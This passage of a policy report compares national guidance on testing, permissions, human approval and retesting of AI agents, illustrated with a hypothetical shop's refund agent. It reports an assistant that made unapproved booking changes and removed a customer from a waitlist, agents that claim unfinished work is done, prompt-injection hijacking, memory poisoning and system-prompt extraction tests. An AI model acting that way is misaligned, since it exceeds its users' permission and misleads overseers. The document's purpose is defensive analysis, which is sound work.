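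A weakness of this advice is that the recommendation to test under changed models, tools and access appears in the chapter for developers and vendors. The agencies have separate chapters on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and each names its main readers. They say operators "may want to reference" the developers' chapter when choosing an agent. But the shop, as the operator, is the one that connects the courier's service or raises the refund limit, perhaps years after the vendor's last test. If it read only the chapters for operators, it would learn to keep testing, since they recommend regular security assessments and attack tests, but it might not learn which changes should prompt a test.

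### Widening freedom and taking it back

The agencies advise "progressive deployment", in which organisations start with restricted access, such as a limited interface or a sandbox, and then increase access and autonomy in phases. People should continue to oversee and understand the agent as it becomes more independent. Organisations should use continuous evaluation to decide "when to expand system scope or when to roll back autonomy and access".

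Other recommendations make it easier for an agent to lose freedom than to gain it. Software should automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and in uncertain cases the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. The agencies do not recommend automatic promotion. They advise against letting agents change their own privileges, and they want safeguards to stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier work by itself. The proposals for gates described earlier also make demotion quick and promotion slow.

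The agencies advise developers to keep earlier versions of an agent so that they can restore one known to behave well. They don't explain how to check that the restored model, memory, tools and permissions match, which is where the checkpoint experiments found many faults.

### Who has to approve what

The agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should stay in quarantine until someone reviews it.

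Several agents can approve moderate-stakes actions in place of a person, but high-stakes actions need both the agents' agreement and a person's approval. How much the extra agents help depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two checking agents misses 20% of bad refunds. If their misses are independent, 4% get past both. If they run on the same model and miss the same refunds, 20% still get through. Before the shop relies on agents to approve one another's work, it should plant bad refunds to measure how often the agents miss the same ones.

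It should do the same with its employees. The agencies make human approval one of their main safeguards but don't recommend measuring how many mistakes the approvers catch. The experiments described earlier suggest that approvers can miss many.

### The missing numbers

The joint guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices, but none sets a pass rate, a number of test runs or a date for retesting. It calls for "regular" assessments and "continuous" evaluation. One organization could give its agent more autonomy after ten clean runs and another after 1,500, and both could reasonably claim to follow the advice.

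Leaving out universal thresholds makes sense because the same document has to serve a power company and a small retailer, and the tolerable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure would do. But the agencies could have told every organisation to set its own thresholds before testing.

"Low-risk" has no cut-off either. A wrong $50 refund is a small loss, but the refund agent also reads customers' names, addresses and purchases. The shop has to decide whether that work is "non-sensitive", and it has an interest in deciding that it is.

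The agencies write that evaluation results can change with minor differences in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". This is hard to reconcile with using evaluation to decide when an agent gets more freedom. Their conclusion partly addresses the problem by advising organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. On that view, a good test result can justify more freedom only where the organisation could absorb the loss if the test was wrong.

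### Can an agent stay on low-risk tasks and still gain autonomy?

The agencies write that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". But the same document explains how to widen an agent's access in phases and how to approve high-stakes actions, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks would never take. It also notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Taken literally, the rule would require some organisations in those sectors to withdraw their agents, which the agencies don't tell them to do.

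In its announcement of the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to adopt agents by "deploying incrementally and limiting them to low-risk tasks".

The simplest way to reconcile them is to keep the task fixed while the agent's autonomy grows. The shop could restrict its agent to questions about parcels, let it draft replies at first and later let it send them. At both stages, the worst mistake is a wrong answer about a parcel. For this to work, the shop has to judge a task's risk as if nobody were checking the agent's work, because the agent will eventually send replies without review.

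The joint guidance can also be read as treating low-risk tasks as a starting point, because its conclusion recommends "beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks". The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was clearer in its notice of 24 July, after the Hugging Face attack. It advised starting with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope", and increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. Under this advice, an agent's tasks can become riskier over time, but the notice doesn't specify how much assurance is enough or who decides.

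The choice between these readings matters less for the shop than it first seems.

| Action | If agents may do only low-risk tasks | If low-risk tasks are just the start |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a customer where a parcel is | The agent can eventually do this alone | The same |
| Refund up to $50 | Allowed if the shop counts this as low-risk | The agent can do this alone after passing its gate |
| Change the account that receives refunds | Employees keep this job | The agent may prepare a change, and a person approves each one |

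Only the last row differs clearly, and even there the agent never acts alone. The stricter reading is better for that row. Account changes are rare, so automating them would save the shop little time, and under the stricter reading an attacker who hijacked the agent couldn't use it to change accounts.

Both readings assume that someone can recognise a low-risk task in advance. On 10 August, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and couldn't undo this. In a notice the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the case as an example of specification gaming, where an agent achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended.

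The agent caused harm through what it could reach, including weaknesses in someone else's system, even though booking a gym class is a very low-risk task. An organisation that sorts its agents by task would have put this one in the safest group. Organisations should instead sort agents by the worst they could do with their tools and access, which an organisation's own settings may not fully show.

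In its August notice, the directorate also told individuals and families to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review and approve what the agents do. The notice includes no steps for giving those agents more autonomy, which is sensible because few households can run a test suite.

### What Australia has added

Australia has published further advice for several different audiences. The strictest wording is in the Australian Government's rules for its own agencies, an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard. Where the joint guidance has "should", the addendum has "must". Agencies must continuously evaluate their agents, and the criteria cover four areas:

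- The agent itself: whether it completes its tasks, copes with unexpected input and stays within its access controls.
- Its tools: whether it picks the right one and passes it the right values, and whether the tool gives consistent replies and recovers from faults.
- Its environment, meaning the systems, data and rules around it: whether these push the agent towards harmful behaviour.
- Its memory: whether it stores, updates and retrieves information accurately, and how long that takes.

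A test of how the refund agent updates its notes might have caught the false refund rule before it affected any payments.

The standard also suggests ground truth evaluation, which compares the agent's results with a prepared set of correct answers. The scores can include precision and recall. Suppose 80 of 100 test requests deserve a refund, and the agent pays 90, 76 of them correctly. Its recall is 95%, because it paid 76 of the 80 customers who deserved a refund. Its precision is about 84%, because 14 of its 90 payments were wrong. A tester who looked only at recall would miss those 14 wrong payments.

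Even these rules set no minimum scores. They require "periodic review and re-validation" but give no interval, so an agency could revalidate monthly or every three years. They also list a second stage of reasoning in which agents evaluate their own output. That may catch some errors, but an agency still needs an outside check because agents sometimes report work as finished when it isn't.

The directorate has since addressed the harness, which the May recommendation on testing doesn't name. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that a well-built harness can matter as much as the model, in an update that Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact* dates to 13 July 2026. The directorate concluded from benchmark tests of hacking ability that a good harness running mid-tier models can achieve results comparable to those of the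 best models. One of its examples, Microsoft's MDASH, coordinates more than 100 specialised agents to find and prove security flaws.

The update is about using AI for cyber defence, and the directorate's main message is that organisations don't need the most advanced models to protect themselves. The same finding matters for testing, because if a better harness can improve an agent's abilities as much as a better model does, a company should retest its agent as fully after changing the harness as after changing the model. It also can't assume that the agent is harmless just because it runs on a weaker model.

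In September, the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* announced guidance on how agent harnesses in general affect security, governance and operational risk. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reported that the directorate regards prompt injection as a permanent weakness and urges controls in the harness. This view is consistent with the public competition described earlier, in which attackers hijacked every model at least once. If the directorate is right, an attack success rate of zero in testing never justifies removing the limits on what a hijacked agent could do.

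On 12 November the Australian Signals Directorate added advice on making the tests themselves safe. *Securing AI testing environments* is for organisations that assess what AI can do in cyber security, especially when the agent can run code, use credentials or reach a network, or when testers have reduced its safeguards. It advises testers to use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly, to rehearse the emergency shutdown, and not to rely only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. The publication doesn't cover agents in live use. It uses "AI testing harness" to mean the controls and monitoring around a test, not the software that runs an agent.

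Other Australian bodies have looked at risks that one organisation can't manage alone. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* describes the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, a Gradient Institute study of interactions between different organisations' agents. The study sorts these interactions by how much governance the agents share. The shop's refund agent and office assistant have one owner, so they would fall under "singular governance". If the refund agent dealt with the courier's agent under an agreed set of rules, that would probably count as "federated governance". A customer's personal agent that files complaints would belong to an "open environment", where the shop has no say in how that agent was tested.

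Australia may also replace some advice with law. After an OpenAI incident affected Services Australia, the agency that delivers welfare and health payments, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method, although the company had been constructive since. It recommends that the government consider requiring AI developers to report AI safety problems, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, within a set time. This would help companies that use agents learn sooner about faults in the models they rely on.

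### Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US

Canada published its own edition of the joint guidance on 21 July and revised the page on 10 September. Its opening part differs only slightly from the Australian edition. Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) recommends adopting agents "cautiously", where the Australian edition says "with security in mind". It also defines agents as systems that rely on a large language model, while the Australian edition allows for other AI models. Canada kept the sentence about using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so the Australian notice of July didn't lead to softer wording in the Canadian edition.

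The National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the UK share responsibility for the joint text. The text also refers readers to the British government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI and its implementation guide. These deal with AI systems in general, so an organisation would have to work out how they apply to an agent whose tools and autonomy change.

American bodies have published more about how to carry out a test. CAISI's hijacking tests, described earlier, are much more specific than advice to conduct red teaming, but they don't include an acceptable attack success rate, so the shop still has to choose one. The October 2026 practices add a condition for restarting tests after an agent has escaped.

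The documents differ most in whom they address and how firmly.

| Document | Main readers | Force | What it asks for on retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, May | Governments, critical infrastructure, industry | Advice | Vary models, tools, access and autonomy; evaluate continuously |
| Australian Government standard | Australian government agencies | "Must" | Evaluate tools, environment and memory; revalidate periodically |
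| Australian notice, July | Businesses and government | Advice | Test regularly; widen autonomy as assurance matures |
| Australian notice, August | Also individuals and families | Advice | Keep a person reviewing and approving actions |
| Australian testing advice, November | Organisations testing AI for cyber security | Advice | Contain the test and rehearse the shutdown |
| US practices, October | Developers of highly capable agents | Voluntary | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming |

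### How lawyers, analysts and vendors responded

Advice can carry some weight even if it isn't law. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), another law firm's summary, says that compliance expectations will rise and tells organisations to build "defensible records of risk mitigation". If the refund agent leaked customers' data, a regulator or a court might ask why the shop had ignored the advice of six government agencies. A signed gate record showing the configuration tested, the results and the expiry date would be a much better answer than a general policy on responsible AI.

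Evidence that organisations follow the guidance is weaker. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* predicts that they will adopt it, and compares it with the Essential Eight, a set of Australian cyber security requirements. Forrester is an analyst firm promoting its own framework, AEGIS, as a way to put the guidance into practice. A survey of how many companies retest their agents after a change would be more informative than this forecast.

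*Agentic AI Security Begins with Prevention*, by the security vendor Airlock Digital, argues that agents act so fast that the damage is done by the time a person reviews their actions, so organisations should control each action as it happens. It cites the joint guidance in support, since the agencies also recommend constraints that agents can't override and a central check on every action.

The argument is sound for reviews done afterwards, and is a good reason to enforce the refund limit in the payment service. It doesn't apply to approval beforehand, because a payment waiting for an employee's approval can't harm anyone yet. Airlock's example, the Hugging Face attack, also fits it poorly, because OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the break-in.

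## How does official guidance in other countries compare?

The Five Eyes agencies advise testing agents under changed tools, models and access, but they address that advice to developers. Singapore tells organisations that run agents, like the online shop, more directly which changes need a review. In the European Union, changing some AI systems can create a legal duty to assess them again.

### Which changes count in Singapore

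Singapore's two main documents on agents are both advisory. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. In its January announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) called the framework the first of its kind in the world. IMDA revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies.

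The revision added a part on managing changes. IMDA suggests that organisations define in advance which events start a review, and it names four kinds of event.

| Kind of trigger | IMDA's examples | What it could be at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Model updates, modified tools | The courier changes its tracking service |
| Environmental | A new domain or business context | The shop starts selling medical devices |
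| Performance | Odd behaviour, worse results | Employees correct 3% of refunds instead of 1% |
| Regulatory | New compliance requirements | A new law lengthens the refund period |

Only the first kind requires a change to the agent itself, so the list would have helped the company in the Five Eyes scenario whose purchasing agent stayed the same while other systems came to depend on it.

IMDA then sorts changes by risk. Minor changes, such as refining a prompt, may get a lighter review. Material changes, such as a model update or a change in autonomy, may need a full governance review. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need a new risk assessment immediately.

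Treating prompt changes as minor is risky. In Muse and colleagues' study, new wording in the instructions cut a coding agent's score by almost six percentage points. The shop can't know that a change is minor until it tests it. A better rule would be to run a short regression test after every change and use IMDA's categories to decide who reviews the results and what else to test.

Somebody also has to notice the change. In one of IMDA's case studies, the team that built a report-drafting agent at the accounting firm PwC Singapore watches for model changes and manages the updates, so its users don't have to.

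### What Singapore advises before launch

Singapore's IMDA recommends testing agents before deployment to check whether they complete their tasks, follow company policy, call the right tools with the right inputs, and handle errors. It also recommends repeating runs, varying the inputs slightly, and testing agents both alone and together.

Two of the case studies describe tests that the shop could copy. In one, the consultancy Knovel tested whether an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited would leak data between departments, using seven user accounts and four areas of data. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and worked up to indirect questions over several turns, such as a property employee asking about a hotel's revenue. They compared the answers with those given to authorised users. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions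 to see whether it would fill in the rest. A tester at the shop could log in as one customer and try to learn about another's order in the same way.

In the other case, Google and Singapore's government tested an agent that fills in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of runs, it included personal details that the application didn't need. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to use everything it was given. A test that checked only whether the form was complete would have passed these runs.

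The second document is *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), which the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published on 17 June after a public consultation. It is written for system owners and adds to the agency's general guidelines on securing AI. CSA advises owners to map an agent's workflow to find where an attacker could get in, and offers controls for each stage of development. IMDA recommends a mapping method called taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through the system, and refers readers to CSA's draft for details. At the shop, the map would show a customer's complaint going into the agent's memory and from there into later refund decisions, which is the route the false refund rule took.

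### Limits and approvals in practice

Like the Five Eyes agencies, IMDA prefers fixed technical limits to instructions in a prompt. It also recommends that people not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. In the Five Eyes example, the insider got the patching agent, whose job required broad access, to delete firewall logs. Following IMDA's recommendation would have prevented this, assuming the insider had no right to delete the logs.

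The data company Terminal 3 applies a stricter version to an agent that runs its payroll. Each month, the head of human resources issues a credential stating which employee records the agent may use and the largest total it may pay. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The agent's authority expires after one payroll cycle, even if nobody remembers to withdraw it.

Dayos, which sells automation software, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

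| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act alone once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Repairing failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, live software releases | Nothing |

The three criteria are sensible, but Dayos's use of them shows how easily a company can misjudge reversibility. Dayos counts every action in the first group as reversible. An impostor who gets an employee's password reset could read that employee's email long before the next audit, and setting another new password wouldn't undo that. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help either, because the impostor would be the one confirming.

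IMDA wants people to approve actions at significant checkpoints, and it gives payments as an example of an irreversible action. Elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, so the shop could still allow small refunds without approval. If the approver is unavailable, the agent should not act.

IMDA also tells organisations to measure whether oversight works by tracking how often people reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. The joint guidance has no such check. IMDA's measures take little effort, but a low rejection rate can mean either that the agent is good or that employees are careless, so the shop would still need to plant wrong refunds to see whether employees catch them.

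GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, gives a real example of widening access in phases. In October 2025 it gave two coding agents to its own staff only, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a list of approved connections. The second phase extends the agents to other government agencies and then to contractors. The case study gives no failure rate or threshold for moving between phases, so another agency could copy the order of the steps but not the standard of evidence for taking them.

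### France and Germany

The French and German cyber agencies, ANSSI and BSI, published joint advice on applying zero trust to systems built on large language models. Zero trust is the security principle that no user or component is trusted by default. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) summarises the main recommendations for IT professionals as limiting access rights, making decisions transparent and having people supervise critical decisions. That page is dated 2026, but ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* dates the advice to August 2025.

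Germany may add advice specifically on agents. A BSI spokesperson said the agency was working on security criteria and best practices for them, according to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw*. Although the headline implies that the guidelines are already out, the article describes work in progress.

### When EU law treats a changed system as new

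The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is law. Its most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that ranks job applicants or judges whether people are creditworthy. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must carry out a conformity assessment before the system goes on sale or into use. This checks the system against requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Providers of recruitment and credit systems do the assessment themselves.

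The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand. The Act therefore requires part of a gate, but the provider sets the thresholds.

A "substantial modification" is a change made after the system has gone on sale or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A high-risk system that has been substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same company keeps using it.

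The Act has no separate rule for an agent that gains a tool, so how it applies depends on what the tool changes. The examples below are interpretations, not decisions by a court or regulator.

| Agent and new tool | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A recruitment agent gets a calendar for booking interviews, which the provider planned and assessed from the start | No substantial modification |
| The same agent gets an unplanned tool that searches applicants' social media and uses the results in its ranking | Probably a substantial modification, because the new data could affect accuracy and bias |
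| The shop's refund agent gets a tool for looking up orders at a second warehouse | The high-risk rules don't apply, because refunds aren't a high-risk use |
| The refund agent gets credit records and starts deciding who may pay in instalments | The agent probably becomes high-risk, because its purpose now includes judging creditworthiness |

In the last case, the shop would take on the provider's duties, even if it had bought the agent from someone else. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought also becomes the provider. Responsibility therefore moves to whoever makes the change, which closes the gap the joint guidance leaves for operators.

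The definition is harder to apply when an agent gets a new model. The recruitment agent may keep the same tools and purpose but rank applicants differently, so the company has to retest its accuracy and bias to find out whether the law requires a new assessment. A provider could describe expected model updates in the original assessment, along with the tests each one must pass. Updates that stayed within that description would then count as planned.

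The legal test also covers fewer changes than an engineer would want it to. If a new model doubled the number of wrong refunds, the shop would lose money, but the high-risk rules wouldn't require a new assessment.

The EU AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, started in August 2025. Under the 2024 text, the high-risk rules start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Companies should check the current legal text before relying on these dates.

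The rules don't apply to most high-risk systems already in use by the start date until their design changes significantly, so adding a tool to an old recruitment agent could bring it under them for the first time.

### The documents side by side

| Document | What triggers a retest | Limits on access | Human approval | Rollback or shutdown | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance (advice) | Changes in tools, models or access; regular assessments | Start narrow, widen in phases, check every request | Before high-impact actions | Keep earlier versions; restrict the agent automatically if it behaves unexpectedly | Separate voluntary US practices ask developers to notify government |
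| Singapore's IMDA framework (advice) | A review after changes in the model, tools, surroundings, results or rules | The least access the task needs, and no more than the user has | At checkpoints such as payments and deletions | A way to take the agent offline, and a fallback | Reporting within the organisation, and a human contact for users |
| French and German principles (advice) | Not among the headline points | Only the access needed | People supervise critical decisions | Not among the headline points | Not among the headline points |
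| EU AI Act (law, high-risk systems) | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Cybersecurity appropriate to the risk | People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system | A means of stopping it; providers must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules | Providers report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days |

IMDA lists the events that trigger a review, so the shop can tell on the day of a model update that a review is due. The EU's trigger depends on the consequences of a change, which makes harmless updates less likely to trigger a review but is harder to apply. The Five Eyes agencies describe what to vary in a test but not which change in a running agent should start one. The shop could use IMDA's list to decide when to test and the EU's criteria to decide whether the results call for a full reassessment.

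The guidance also differs on human involvement. The Five Eyes agencies and IMDA want a person to approve certain actions before they happen. The EU's general rule requires that people be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system. A company could meet that rule with a trained supervisor and a stop button, but the agent might still complete a harmful payment before the supervisor reacted.

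The guidance differs most on reporting. The EU sets deadlines, but only for serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Overpaying 40 customers by $30 each wouldn't qualify, even if the refund agent were a high-risk system. The voluntary US practices cover many more events, including cases where an agent breaks its operator's limits without harming anyone.

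### What happened when countries tested the same agents

National AI safety institutes have run three joint exercises that bear on whether two countries would get the same result from giving the same agent the same test. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model as a trial of working together. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) introduces the second, which Singapore, Japan and the UK led, on whether results change with the language of the test.

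The third exercise tested agents. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission took part. They published first results in July 2025 and the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. One part tested whether agents leak private information or help with fraud, and the other tested their hacking ability.

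In the first part, two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The report doesn't name the models, but Model A was larger than Model B. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained an attacker's hidden instruction. A third group was innocent but risky, such as posting a set of tweets when one contains a password. The tools were simulated. People judged every run, and two other models judged the runs separately.

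| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | about 46% | about 23% |
| Lowest language | about 33% | about 14% |
| Highest language | about 57% | about 35% |

The best pass rates reached about 99% in the earlier exercise, which tested conversation. The models and tasks were different, so UK AISI suggests only that the results may point to greater safety problems with agents.

The pass rate mixes harmful behaviour with incompetence, unlike the scores in *V3AST-Bench*. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or, in the third group, if it couldn't work the tools. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of innocent tasks in English. A pass rate of 46% therefore doesn't mean that the agent did harm in the other 54% of runs.

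The differences between languages are also hard to interpret. With 156 tasks and one run of each, a measured rate of 46% has a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 54%. If the tasks in two languages were independent, their scores could easily differ by ten points through chance alone. Only Model A had a slightly higher average in English than in the other languages, and no language was consistently safer across the different kinds of task.

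Some of the remaining differences came from the tests themselves. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, so the tool failed. Annotators also disagreed about what was safe, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some gave unclear cases a pass or fail, while others marked them as impossible to judge. Different countries judged different languages, so a low score in one language could reflect a less safe agent, a poor translation or a stricter annotator.

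Using AI judges everywhere wouldn't solve this problem. Of two judges tested, one disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both tended to be more lenient than people, but were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of task. A country that relied on such a judge could mistake the judge's weakness in a language for a difference in the agent's safety.

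Singapore ran all the main tests in this part and sent the results to the other countries. The exercise therefore shows how hard it is to translate and judge the same test, but not whether nine countries running it separately would have got the same results.

### How test settings change a hacking score

For the second part, the UK institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests themselves. The European Commission had announced its office's role in July 2025 in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The three testers agreed on a starting setup and then varied one setting at a time for two open models, E and F. They used two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench (40 tasks) and the much easier Intercode (79 tasks).

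The choice of exercises had the largest effect on the success rate. Changing the prompt had no significant effect. The temperature setting affected Model E but not Model F. Doubling Model E's text allowance barely helped, even though the model had used up its allowance on about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks.

Removing a tool had no significant effect either. The agents had one tool for running commands and another for running Python programs, and they could do much of the same work with either. Both kinds of software also stayed installed on the machine. Shortening an agent's list of tools may therefore not limit what it can do. If the shop removes the refund function but leaves the agent a general tool for running commands and a key to the payment service, the agent may still be able to issue refunds.

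The number of attempts and the scoring rule also affect the score. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not all. If one country counted a task as solved after a single success and another required ten out of ten, their scores for the same runs would differ by 57 percentage points. To compare results, countries need to publish the scoring rule, number of attempts, harness and settings along with the score.

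### Is official guidance converging?

Official guidance in other countries is worded similarly. The Five Eyes agencies, Singapore, France and Germany all recommend limiting an agent's access and involving people in its most consequential actions. The Five Eyes agencies and Singapore also recommend widening access gradually.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the agencies had reached their conclusions independently, because they work together and read the same research. Digital Watch's *France’s ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems* reports that Canada, Singapore, Germany and the UK were among those that co-signed ANSSI's earlier guidance on AI risk. CSA prepared its addendum with international partners. Similar sentences in these documents therefore partly reflect that cooperation.

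Organizations can also use the same terms differently. IMDA takes its levels of human involvement from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale but lists four levels instead of the original five, and MSD, a drug company in IMDA's case studies, has five levels of its own. The EU and US define "incident" differently, too.

Countries agree much less on what organizations must do. The Five Eyes guidance and the Singaporean framework are voluntary for companies. Australia's standard for AI agents binds only its own government agencies. The EU's duties are enforceable, but the most relevant ones cover only high-risk systems. If the refund agent gained the parcel-tracking tool, the Singaporean framework would call for a review and the Five Eyes guidance would support testing, but the EU's high-risk rules wouldn't apply. None of them specifies what pass rate the agent should reach.

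These governments have converged on broad principles, but not on legal duties or the standard of evidence. This doesn't establish that the whole world is converging. China, India, Japan and South Korea have their own AI policies, and taking part in a joint test, as Japan and South Korea did, doesn't commit a country to the same rules for companies.

Because the principles are shared, one set of tests, logs and access limits would let the shop meet much of the advice from every jurisdiction. It could add an EU assessment if the agent's purpose became high-risk. Reporting duties might converge first. If Australia adopts its review's proposal to make AI developers report safety problems within a set time, it will have a reporting deadline, as the EU does. The two would still need to agree on what counts as an incident before anyone could compare their figures.
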